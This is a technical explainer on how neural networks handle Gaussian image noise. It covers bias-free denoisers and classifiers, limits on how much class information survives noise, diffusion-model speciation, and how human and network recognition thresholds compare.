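Inside the training range, networks with and without additive constants (bias terms) perform practically equally. At σ = 105, outside that range, the typical error per pixel is about 56 with bias terms and 17 without. When Huang and Dragotti trained and tested networks at the same single noise level, the version without bias terms scored slightly lower, by 0.10 to 0.16 decibels.

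Their own denoiser, WINNet, instead estimates the noise level of each image and rescales its internal thresholds to fit, which gives 23.46 decibels at σ = 105. Estimating the noise level is not enough by itself, because BUIFD, an older denoiser that also does this, reached only 15.98 decibels in the same test.

### What changes when the constants are gone

A bias-free ReLU network has a simple property: for any input y and any number α ≥ 0,

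f(αy) = αf(y).

The proof goes layer by layer. Multiplying a layer's input by a positive α multiplies every weighted sum by α, since W(αy) = αWy. The signs of the sums stay the same, so each ReLU keeps or removes the same values as before, and its output is also multiplied by α. The factor α therefore passes through every layer to the output. Skip connections preserve it because they only add or concatenate signals. Adding a constant b breaks this scaling, because W(αy) + b does not equal α(Wy + b) unless b is zero or α is 1.

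For the test at σ = 90 after training on levels up to 10, write the noisy image as

x + 90n = 9(x/9 + 10n).

For the input x + 90n, the bias-free network's output is exactly nine times its output for x/9 + 10n, which is the same picture at a ninth of its contrast, with noise at the top of the training range. Rescaling is older than bias-free networks. In *One Size Fits All*, Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) credit Wang and Morel with scaling image intensities in 2014 to suit a denoiser trained at one noise level. A bias-free network makes that step unnecessary.

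The network must still cope with a very faint picture. In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) explain why a denoiser usually can. In a network that handles rescaling correctly, the difficulty of a small patch depends mainly on how much its pixel values vary relative to the noise. A patch with a standard deviation of 50 in noise of 50 is about as hard as one of 10 in noise of 10. Photographs contain many nearly flat areas, such as sky or walls, so training on weak noise already includes many patches that are faint relative to the noise.

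Saied and Fleuret measured how far patch difficulties overlap between noise levels by counting the test patches that fell within the interval containing the central 95% of difficulties at each training level. The interval for training at σ = 10 covers 88% of patches at σ = 50, but the interval for training at σ = 50 covers only 19% of patches at σ = 10. Their denoisers accordingly generalised better from weak to strong noise than from strong to weak.

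The accuracy grids show the opposite for classifiers, whose accuracy usually suffers more from too little training noise than from too much. This is probably because a denoiser can treat a patch of sky as an ordinary example of a faint picture, while a classifier has to recognise a whole object, and few training photographs show a whole object at a ninth of normal contrast.

Scaling also affects how a denoiser averages pixels. Each row of A_y lists the weights the network gives the noisy pixels to compute one output pixel, so a row works as a filter fitted to that place in the image. In a bias-free network, A_y is the same for y and αy, so the filters depend on the strength of the noise relative to the image. Mohan and colleagues plotted these filters at several noise levels. As the noise grew, the filters widened to average over more pixels but still followed the boundaries between regions.

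The widening removes detail. Mohan and colleagues estimated how many independent image features the denoiser preserves, out of 1,600 possible in a patch of 40 by 40 pixels. The number fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. Each preserved feature lets through noise with a variance of σ², so the mean squared error is about σ² times the number of features, and therefore grows roughly in proportion to σ. Doubling the noise roughly doubles the error, whereas with a fixed set of features the error would quadruple. Bias-free networks trained only on noise levels up to 10 followed this pattern far beyond their training range.

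Mohan and colleagues show experimentally that the constants prevent generalisation and that removing them allows it, but they acknowledge that they have not fully explained how the network then succeeds. The benefit is also specific to noise. In preliminary tests on images that were both blurred and noisy, bias-free networks generalised to new noise levels but did no better than ordinary ones at new blur levels. This makes sense because a more blurred image is not a rescaled version of a less blurred one.

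Evidence also comes from a more modern design, Markou's 2026 bias-free denoiser, a small network with 0.82 million parameters. It was trained on noise up to a σ of about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. Its score fell without a sudden drop, from 28.9 decibels at σ = 65 to 22.8 at 150 and 20.0 at 200.

These figures are somewhat better than a standard test would give, because Markou clips the noisy pixels before the network receives them, which removes part of the noise. At σ = 200, the clipped input scores 7.4 decibels before any denoising, while unclipped input would score 2.1. On one set of photographs, Markou found that clipping raised the denoiser's score by 0.28 decibels at σ = 15 and by 2.23 at σ = 50. Its effect on the denoiser's score at σ = 150 and 200 is unknown.

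Markou also did not train a version with constants for comparison, and names this as the missing control. The results show that a bias-free network can work at three times its highest training noise, but not that the same network with constants would have failed. The evidence against the constants therefore comes from the paired comparisons by Mohan and colleagues and by Huang and Dragotti.

### From stronger noise to lower contrast in a classifier

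A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If it has no bias terms, multiplying an input y by a positive number α multiplies every score by the same positive number. The order of the scores doesn't change, so y and αy get the same label. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proves this and tests it by multiplying the pixel values of clean images by smaller and smaller numbers.

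| Dataset and network | Constants | Full strength | × 0.25 | × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual network | with | 67.6% | 19.9% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual network | without | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | with | 75.4% | 66.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | without | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

Removing the constants lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. When Geng and colleagues added rescaled pictures to the training data, networks with constants did as well as networks without them at moderate contrast, but they still did poorly when the multiplier was as small as 0.001.

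The same property turns a test with stronger noise into a test with lower contrast. Suppose a bias-free classifier g trains at noise level σ and faces noise k times as strong. Since x + kσn = k(x/k + σn),

g(x + kσn) = g(x/k + σn).

The two labels agree for every picture and every noise pattern, so the two accuracies are identical. A network trained at σ = 0.1 therefore has the same accuracy on pictures with noise of 0.4 as on pictures at a quarter of their contrast with noise of 0.1. Its accuracy at the stronger noise depends on how well it generalises to low contrast at the noise level it was trained on.

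The table shows that a bias-free classifier's accuracy does not change at a quarter of full strength, but this does not establish that the classifier has solved the problem. Geng and colleagues dimmed clean pictures, and the scaling property only covers cases where picture and noise shrink together. In x/4 + 0.1n, only the picture has been dimmed, so the proof does not guarantee that the classifier will still find the object.

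Training on faint pictures does not avoid this either. For a bias-free classifier, learning to label x/4 + 0.1n is essentially the same task as learning to label x + 0.4n, so this would in effect be training at the test noise level. Removing the additive constants prevents failures caused by the absolute size of the signals inside the network, but the network still has to recognise an object that is weaker relative to the noise than any in its training. At some point, the noise leaves too little information to identify the class.

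The equivalence is exact only if the test does not clip the noisy pixels and zero stands for mid-grey, as it does on the −1 to 1 scale. Clipping x + 0.4n removes far more than clipping x/4 + 0.1n, and if zero is not mid-grey, multiplying by 1/k also darkens the picture. When both conditions hold, a bias-free classifier gives the same label in an SSNR test, where the picture fades, as in a test at the equivalent σ.

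Removing the constants may also make a classifier's confidence harder to trust. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. In the equation above, both inputs get the same label, but the scores for x + kσn are k times as large as those for x/k + σn, so the probabilities are more extreme. By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, an ordinary network's predictions often approach a fixed value, close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. If the classes are equally common, that guess gives every class the same probability.

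A drift towards a fixed output might also explain why the clean-trained networks that Jang and colleagues tested kept classifying heavily noisy images as "hare", "cat" or "couch", since one class still has the highest probability when all the probabilities are nearly equal. A bias-free network has no such fixed output, because its scores grow in proportion to the input.

Good denoising does not guarantee good recognition. The denoisers described here are trained to minimise average pixel error, to which small details contribute little. Two bird species may differ only in a stripe above the eye. If the denoiser drops that stripe as noise grows, the output can look clean and have a good PSNR while the species is no longer recognisable. Saied and Fleuret warn that denoising "can alter visual evidence". Conversely, a classifier does not have to restore the picture, so it may recognise an object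 that a denoiser would render badly.

### Normalisation layers and transformers

The proof covers only weighted sums and ReLUs, but most current networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a convenient range. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in convolutional networks, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, and the mean and the added constant act as biases even in a network with no others. Markou, like Mohan and colleagues, removed the mean and the constant and kept only the division and the learned factor, which preserves the scaling property once training is over. Geng and colleagues instead dropped batch normalisation or replaced it with other methods.

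The stored batch-normalisation values also describe signals at the training noise level. Stronger noise raises the average output of ReLUs, as calculated above, so the values no longer fit. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) found a related problem in ImageNet classifiers whose inputs were rescaled and shifted. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation made the classifiers more robust than they were with the published values. The experiment did not involve added noise, but the same correction is a plausible remedy for stronger noise if the user has enough images at the new level to recompute the values.

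Transformers usually lack the scaling property f(αy) = αf(y), under which doubling the input doubles the output. They usually contain layer normalisation, which divides the signals by their own current spread instead of a stored one, so doubling the layer's input leaves its output unchanged. Markou reports that one such layer is enough to break the property, raising the relative error from below 0.0001 to about 0.9. Transformers also divide an image into patches and use attention, which sets how strongly each patch influences the others. Attention breaks the property too, because its softmax step depends on the absolute size of the signals.

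Saied and Fleuret found that transformer denoisers fail at noise levels away from the one they were trained on. They trained SwinIR at σ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale and tested it at σ = 90, where its output degraded severely. Restormer, another transformer, also did well only near its training level.

Their remedy leaves the inside of the network alone. With m for the mean of the noisy image's pixel values and s for their standard deviation, they compute

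f(y) = s·g((y − m)/s) + m,

where g can be any network. The procedure standardises the image, denoises it, and then restores its original brightness and contrast. The result has the scaling property exactly, and adding a constant brightness to the input simply adds the same brightness to the output. Saied and Fleuret also prove that every function with these two properties can be written in this form, so the wrapper rules out no denoiser that has them.

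The wrapped SwinIR remained stable at σ = 90. In a harder test, Saied and Fleuret used versions of SwinIR trained at σ = 10 to reconstruct pictures from 10% of their pixels, with a step-by-step procedure that starts from noise of σ = 255. The wrapped network reached 23.87 decibels and the unwrapped one 6.08. Training an unwrapped SwinIR on all levels from 0 to 55 helped, but its performance was still less steady than with the wrapper, and its departure from the scaling property grew above σ = 55. When the test noise matched the training noise, the wrapper changed DnCNN's score by at most 0.15 decibels.

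A classifier would need only the half of the wrapper that standardises the input, because it has no picture to restore. A denoiser must also return the original brightness and contrast to its output, and one that only standardised its input did badly in Saied and Fleuret's tests. If a classifier standardises each image by that image's own mean and standard deviation, its label cannot depend on overall brightness or contrast, whatever layers follow, so the contrast equivalence holds for transformers as well. The common practice of standardising with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset does not have this effect, because it applies the same shift and scaling to every image.

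Standardising keeps the overall strength of the input constant, but the ratio of picture to noise still changes. For a picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the standardised input at σ = 0.1 contains the picture with a standard deviation of 0.93 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.37. At σ = 0.4, the figures are 0.53 and 0.85. A network trained at σ = 0.1 was not trained on so weak a picture in so much noise. Saied and Fleuret tested only denoisers, and Geng and colleagues tested classifiers only on clean pictures, so neither experiment measures how much either change would improve a classifier's accuracy in stronger noise.

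## How much noise can an image carry before its class can no longer be read from it?

No network, however it is designed or trained, can recover information that noise has removed from an image. Information about the class fades gradually as σ rises, but no noise level removes all of it. At a given σ, more of it remains when the images are high-resolution or the classes look very different. In 2026, a small network still labelled 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at σ = 2, where guessing would score 10%. On the 0 to 1 scale used, the typical error in each pixel at that σ is twice the difference between black and white. The best possible classifier would do at least as well, but nobody can calculate how much better it would do on photographs.

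### Class information and the lowest achievable error

Suppose we know how common each class is and what its images look like. For a noisy image y, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class c:

P(c | y) = p(y | c)·P(c) / Σₖ p(y | k)·P(k).

P(c) is the share of images that belong to class c, and p(y | c) is the probability density of getting y by drawing an image from that class and adding noise. If the result for a noisy image is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog, the best answer is "cat", and it will be wrong for 30% of such images. The Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, is the average of this error over all noisy images.

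Class information expresses the same probabilities in bits. Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, define it as

H(c) − H(c | y),

the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the noisy image, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common classes, it can be at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Class information and the lowest achievable error do not always move together. A noisy CIFAR-10 picture that rules out the four vehicle classes but leaves the six animals equally likely supplies 0.74 bits, although the best guess is still right only one time in six.

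More noise can never increase the information an image carries about its class. Adding independent noise of σ = 0.4 to an image with noise of σ = 0.3 gives exactly an image with noise of σ = 0.5, because the variances add (0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25). The best classifier for σ = 0.3 must therefore do at least as well as the best classifier for σ = 0.5, since one could always add the extra noise and use the latter. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. Clipping a noisy image can only remove more information, but with clipping, adding noise to the cleaner image no longer reproduces the noisier one exactly.

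Class information also never reaches zero at any finite σ if the classes have different clean distributions. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, describe the distribution of noisy images as a convolution, which replaces each clean image with a Gaussian centered on it and adds up the Gaussians. This weakens the fine structure of the clean distribution but never removes any of it completely, because the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is nowhere zero. Two classes with different clean distributions therefore have different noisy distributions at every σ. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier always beats chance, though the margin may become too small to measure.

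### The case of two images

With only two possible images, the lowest achievable error has an exact formula. Let the images a and b be equally likely and a distance D apart. The density of Gaussian noise falls with distance, so the best classifier chooses whichever image is nearer to y. If the true image is a, the classifier errs when the noise carries y more than halfway towards b. Only the component of the noise along the line from a to b matters, and this is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The lowest achievable error is the probability that this draw exceeds D/2:

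Φ(−D/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The pixel scale does not matter as long as D and σ use the same one.

For D = 4, the error is about 0.003% at σ = 0.5, 2.3% at 1, 15.9% at 2 and 30.9% at 4. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the error by about 700, while doubling it from 2 to 4 only roughly doubles the error. Even at σ = 40, the error is 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

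Two CIFAR-10 photographs are usually much more than 4 apart on the 0 to 1 scale. At a distance of 4, their pixel values would typically differ by only 0.07, so the two pictures would look nearly alike. Two pictures with a typical difference of 0.25 are about 14 apart, and at σ = 1 the best classifier would confuse them only a few times in a trillion. That is far better than any network does on CIFAR-10 at this noise level, because the two-image classifier only has to choose between two known pictures, while a network has to label new ones.

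A slightly more realistic model lets the images within each class vary. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) treats each class as a round Gaussian cloud of images with standard deviation s in every direction, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance D apart. For an image from the first class, the log-odds in favour of that class are normally distributed with mean λ/2 and variance λ, where λ = D²/(s² + σ²). The best classifier errs when these log-odds are negative, which happens with probability Φ(−√λ/2). Setting s to zero recovers the two-image formula. The table shows the lowest achievable error for D = 4.

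| Noise level (σ) | Two known images (s = 0) | Two varied classes (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 31.4% |

Variety within the classes causes most of the error when the noise is weak and little of it when the noise is strong. Real classes, however, are not round clouds. Two photographs of dogs on different backgrounds can be further apart than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat on the same lawn, and no known formula describes the shape of the set of all dog pictures.

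Adding classes increases the error because there are more wrong answers. With ten images, each at distance 4 from all the others, and σ = 1, any particular wrong image has a 2.3% chance of being nearer to y than the right one is. The error is therefore at least 2.3% and at most nine times that, or 20.5%. With 1,000 classes, this upper limit exceeds 100% and so doesn't constrain the error.

### Why no single σ marks the limit

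Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect of resolution with a photograph of a hummingbird in two sizes, 56 by 56 and 224 by 224 pixels. They add noise of the same strength, σ = 0.5, to each pixel in both versions. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one.

The proof relies on averaging. Replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its mean halves the image's width and height. It also halves the standard deviation of the noise, because the noise in each new pixel is the mean of four independent draws. Doing this twice averages 4-by-4 blocks and divides the standard deviation by four, so a 224-by-224 image with σ = 0.5 becomes a 56-by-56 image with σ = 0.125. A classifier for the large image can begin with this step, so it can do at least as well at σ = 0.5 as the best classifier for the small image does at σ = 0.125. It may do better, because averaging discards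 fine detail that it could use. The calculation is exact only without clipping, which shifts the average of very dark and very bright areas.

The two-image formula gives the same result. Making two pictures four times as wide and tall by repeating their pixels multiplies the distance D between them by four, so the error stays the same if σ also grows fourfold.

Object size should matter in the same way as image size. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, calculated the faintest disk that the best possible observer can detect in noise. Sensitivity grew roughly with the square root of the disk's area, so a disk twice as wide could have about half the contrast and still be detected. A bird that fills the frame should therefore remain recognisable in much stronger noise than one far away in the sky.

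For this reason, noise levels are hard to compare across datasets. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, a seventh of the usual 224 for ImageNet. If the CIFAR-10 originals were available at 224 pixels, σ = 1.75 would leave at least as much class information in them as σ = 0.25 leaves in the 32-pixel versions.

### What trained networks can still read

Nobody can calculate the lowest achievable error for photographs, so the best available evidence comes from matched models, which are networks trained and tested at the same noise level. If a matched model labels 60% of noisy test images correctly, the images still contain enough information for at least 60% accuracy. Pal and Sulam assume that learning succeeds completely, so that training on noisy images yields the best possible classifier for them. In practice it rarely does, so a matched model's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable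 accuracy.

Ford and colleagues published an early set of such figures. Their ImageNet networks reached 73.9% accuracy at σ = 0.1, 65.2% at 0.4 and 54.0% at 0.8. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. The networks are only loosely matched models, because their training noise ranged from zero up to the stated level.

Ford and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but for CIFAR-10 it is very probably 0 to 1, since they give the size of small deliberate changes as 8/255 in the same units. The ImageNet scale is less clear. Their network for σ = 0.4 scored 65.2% on its own noise but only 57% on the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which is nominally weaker at 0.38 on the 0 to 1 scale. This may be because their ImageNet figures use the −1 to 1 scale, on which 0.4 equals 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, so the two heaviest ImageNet-C levels would lie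 above that network's training range. They may instead have added their own noise at a higher resolution, or included weaker noise in the test as they did in training. Until someone settles this, the 54.0% at "0.8" should not count as evidence about noise of 0.8 on the 0 to 1 scale.

Better figures now exist for CIFAR-10. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) trained a small residual network that receives the noise level as an extra input. The training noise ranged from 0.025 to 5 on the 0 to 1 scale, with equal weight on each doubling. The noise levels in the table are converted from Khilar's −1 to 1 scale.

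| σ (−1 to 1 scale) | σ (0 to 1 scale) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 76.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 48.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.4% |

Accuracy does not collapse at any noise level. Over the last three rows, it falls by about 15 points each time the noise doubles. These numbers are only lower bounds, and at weak noise they are clearly too low. At σ = 0.025, Ford and colleagues' network scored 94.8%, almost 10 points higher.

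### Lost information or failure to learn

At σ = 0.25 the order is reversed, with Khilar's network scoring 76.0% and Ford and colleagues' network 62.2%. Images with this much noise therefore still carry enough information for at least 76% accuracy, so about 14 points of the Ford network's error came from a failure to learn. If Ford and colleagues' test also included weaker noise, the true difference is even larger.

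At σ = 0.25, the network correctly labelled 99.4% of the noisy training pictures but only 62.2% of the noisy test pictures. The noise was equally strong in both, so it cannot by itself explain the 37-point gap. The network had probably memorised the 50,000 training pictures and could recognise them through fresh noise, which the two-image calculation shows is easy. At σ = 0.025, the gap was only about 5 points. Memorising did more harm as noise increased, perhaps because heavy noise hides details that would otherwise help the network label new pictures.

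Khilar's network had less opportunity to memorise the training pictures because it was trained for 25 passes over them, compared with 200 for Ford and colleagues' network, and on a much wider range of noise. Being given the noise level may also have helped. The comparison shows how much accuracy better training can recover, but the two networks differ in too many ways to identify which change recovered it.

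The pattern is different on ImageNet. At Ford and colleagues' σ = 0.8, accuracy was 65.2% on noisy training pictures and 54.0% on noisy test pictures. This 11-point gap is smaller than the 16-point gap for a network trained and tested on clean pictures (91.5% and 75.9%). Noise at this level allows training accuracy well above 65.2%, because a program that stored every training picture and chose the one nearest to the noisy image would make almost no errors on those pictures. The network scored lower because it could not memorise over a million pictures, so its training accuracy partly reflects its own capacity. A small gap shows that the network does about as well on new pictures as on old ones, but a better network might do better on both.

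The two causes can be separated cleanly only when the experimenter knows exactly how the images arise. Reith and Wandell used simulated camera images to compare an 18-layer residual network with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible decision from the known probabilities. The task was to decide whether an image contained a particular pattern. The noise came from the random arrival of photons, about 300 per pixel, so it was Poisson rather than Gaussian. They trained the network on 300,000 noisy examples for each pattern and contrast, and measured the contrast it needed to reach a fixed level of performance, equivalent to an error of about 23%.

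The network's sensitivity was on average 3% below the ideal observer's for regular stripes, 6% below for faces and 18% below for repetitive textures. For irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network, and even a simple linear classifier sometimes beat the network. The information was present in all of these images, but the network failed to extract most of it from the irregular textures. These results are for 2019 networks, and a newer design might learn the irregular textures.

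This comparison is limited because the ideal observer must know the exact pattern in advance. We can calculate the best possible answer to "Is this particular face present?" but not to "Is there a dog in this photograph?" Human performance is another reference point for photographs, but it is also a lower bound, since a person who fails to recognise an image may have missed information that is still there.

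### When a diffusion model settles on a class

Research on diffusion models approaches the question in reverse, because these models generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. At first the image could still become anything, but after some point it can only become, say, a horse. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call this point the speciation time. To locate it, they pause the process, restart it twice from the same noisy image with different random steps, and measure how often both runs end in the same class. With two equally common classes, this share falls from 100% with no noise to 50% with pure noise.

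Their formula for the speciation time is

Λe^(−2t) = 1,

where t is the time for which noise has been accumulating and Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Correcting for the way diffusion models fade the picture gives σ² = e^(2t) − 1 at time t. Speciation therefore happens at σ² = Λ − 1. When Λ is large, this is the point at which the noise is about as strong as the data's own largest variation.

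The class can still usually be read at that point. For two known images a distance D apart, the data have a standard deviation of D/2 along the line between them, so speciation occurs at σ ≈ D/2. The lowest achievable error at that noise level is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Biroli and colleagues find that the two restarts agree about 77.5% of the time at the speciation time. The restarts' disagreement rate of about 22.5% is higher than the best classifier's error rate because each restart draws a class at random according to its probability, while the best classifier always picks the most probable one.

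Khilar used restarts to measure class information in real pictures. For a perfect diffusion model, the share of restarts that end in class c equals P(c | y), the probability that defines class information. Khilar paused the generation of 320 CIFAR-10 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each image 12 times from each level, 46,080 restarts in total. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the finished images. By Khilar's criterion, the class is settled at a given σ if no more than one restart in twelve ends in a different class from the original run, both there and at all weaker noise levels tested.

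The choice between vehicle and animal was settled below a median σ of about 1.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the exact class below about 0.55. These levels depend heavily on how strictly "settled" is defined. For two animal classes, such as cat and deer, the median is 0.44 if up to 5% of restarts may end in the other class, and 1.5 if up to 20% may. The restarts come from a trained model rather than a perfect one, but on average they agreed closely with the probabilities from Khilar's noise-trained classifier.

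With plain added noise, the transition always extends over a range of σ proportional to the speciation level, as the formula Φ(−D/2σ) implies. Handke and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that it does not sharpen. Several papers describe the change as a phase transition, which suggests a sharp limit. Biroli and colleagues prove a sharp threshold for a simple two-class model, but only as the number of pixel values grows without limit and on their time scale, which is close to the logarithm of σ. As the number of pixel values increases, speciation happens later on that scale while its width stays the same, so it looks narrower relative to the whole process.

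Two papers from November 2026 add that the noise level depends on what researchers measure. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* notes that speciation is smooth for any fixed number of dimensions, and that different ways of measuring it can give different noise levels. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* distinguishes a definition based on the best possible classification of the noisy image from one based on when the distribution of noisy images develops separate peaks. Only the first measures class information, because the noisy images of two classes can merge into one peak while an image near the edge still clearly belongs to one class.

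A related experiment adds noise to a photograph and then removes it with a diffusion model. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which reports this test on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, a classifier's outputs for the original and restored pictures stayed similar up to about 60% of the diffusion time and then diverged sharply. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the class can change abruptly in this test while the average pixel error rises smoothly, because the class depends on many pixels together. Both results are given as positions on a model's noise schedule, so they do not translate directly into a σ for other images. A restored picture of the wrong class also does not prove that the noisy image had lost its class, since the model may have sampled a less probable class by chance.

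The diffusion results also show that a dataset has no single noise limit, even when all its images have the same resolution. In their 2025 paper on CIFAR-10, Handke and colleagues found that a model can distinguish deer from cars at higher noise than it can more similar classes. On ImageNet, the 2026 paper reports that "tiger shark" emerges at high noise levels and over a broad range, while "paintbrush" emerges only at much lower ones. A photograph of a shark in open water differs from most others in overall colour and layout, which can be recovered from a noisy image by averaging over many pixels. Recognising a paintbrush probably depends on fine detail, which noise hides at lower levels.

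## At what noise level do people stop recognising the image, and do networks go further?

People correctly classify briefly shown pictures of everyday objects about half the time when the pixel noise has a σ of about 0.49, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Networks trained only on clean pictures fall to the same accuracy at less than a third of that noise level. But a network trained on noisy pictures can tolerate more noise than people can, so a picture that people fail to recognise may still contain information about its class.

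### How researchers measure a human threshold

Human accuracy declines gradually as noise rises, so there is no single level at which people stop recognising pictures. Researchers instead choose an accuracy, which for Jang and colleagues was 50%, and find the noise level at which people reach it. Each of their 20 volunteers and the eight clean-trained networks sorted the same 800 greyscale pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, teapots and sports cars. The volunteers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds at one of ten SSNR levels between 0.05 and 0.75, then pressed a key to choose a category. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of each person and each network, and read off the SSNR at which the curve crossed 50%.

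| Type of noise | Threshold of 20 people (SSNR) | Threshold of 8 networks (SSNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each pixel | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Spatially correlated (cloud-like) | 0.315 | 0.446 |

People had lower thresholds than the networks for both types of noise, so they tolerated more of it. Their threshold in pixel noise, where their accuracy was 50%, is equivalent to a σ of about 0.49. That accuracy is eight times chance, so they were still recognising many of the pictures.

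The fading of the picture in an SSNR test probably has little effect on how well people recognise it. In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) cut picture contrast to 20% before adding noise, to avoid clipping. In a separate check, they found that the lower contrast did not significantly affect people's accuracy.

People found the cloud-like noise harder than pixel noise, while seven of the eight networks found pixel noise harder. Findings from *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* may explain this difference. People recognise objects through a band of spatial frequencies 1.5 octaves wide, and noise outside this band has little effect on them. Spatial frequency measures how fine a detail is, and an octave is a doubling of frequency. Networks typically use a band about four octaves wide. Most of the power in pixel noise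 lies in the finest details, so much of it may fall outside the human band but inside the wider band that networks use.

### The first comparisons

People also did much better than networks in earlier experiments. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of the 2018 paper on generalisation, tested five people and three well-known networks of the time on 16 categories. The pictures again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that limits further processing in the brain. The noise was uniform, and its strength is given as a width, which sets the bounds of the random values and is not σ. The table shows the widths at which people and networks had roughly equal accuracy.

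| Accuracy | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| About 17% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

People tolerated noise three to six times as wide as networks did. Mild noise, with a width of 0.1, lowered people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1% and VGG-16's from 89.9% to 44.0%.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart. They used Gaussian noise with σ from 40 to 200 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 0.16 to 0.78 on the 0 to 1 scale), going this high because people in preliminary tests still had high accuracy at 100. Participants had unlimited time and could look at example pictures of each breed while deciding. They beat the networks, even those trained on noise over the whole test range.

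The procedure may have exaggerated the difference. Each picture appeared first at the heaviest noise level and came back at a lower level only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the lower levels. Someone guessing at random each time would score 10% at the heaviest level but 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) by the fifth and mildest. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that keeps giving the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts. Repeated guessing can inflate every score except those at the heaviest level.

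### One answer for every noisy picture

In heavy noise, networks often give the same answer for most pictures. At a noise width of 0.35 in the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all pictures, GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for 86%, and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People were right nearly half the time at the same noise level.

You can't detect this collapse from accuracy alone, because if the categories are equally common, a network that always answers "bottle" scores the same as random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues also measured the entropy of the answers, which is 4 bits when they are spread evenly over 16 categories and 0 when they are all the same. At noise widths of 0.6 and above, the entropy was close to 0 for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, while people still spread their answers over the categories.

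The favourite category differed between networks and between types of damage, and did not simply reflect how common that category was in the training pictures. It therefore seems to depend on how a particular network reacts to a particular kind of noise. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks may process noise as part of the object's texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the object.

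Training on noise reduces the bias towards a few answers. In heavy noise, Dodge and Karam's original networks put most pictures into one or two breeds, but the noise-trained versions did so less. Some bias can remain even when the image is only noise. On such images, the noise-trained VGG-19 of Jang and colleagues strongly favoured "hare", and a version trained only on clean pictures favoured "bison". One answer is as good as another when the image contains no information, but this bias makes hares look easy to recognise at any noise level. Jang and colleagues therefore left out the affected pictures when they compared thresholds picture by picture.

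Newer models can behave similarly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on artificial scenes of simple objects. The models included LLaVA-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B. As noise increased, their answers tended to flip from "Yes" to "No", and accuracy fell towards 0%, which implies that the correct answer was nearly always "Yes". If "Yes" and "No" had been correct equally often, the same flip would have given about 50% accuracy, and the models would have appeared to be guessing. "No" may also be a sensible answer when the object in question is no longer visible, so the flip may have a different cause from the older networks' "bottle" answers.

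### Networks that outlast people

Noise training can reverse the ranking of people and networks. The VGG-19 that Jang and colleagues trained on clean pictures and both types of noise had a lower 50% threshold than any of the 20 people in tests with either type. The test pictures were new to the network, so it could not have relied on memorising them.

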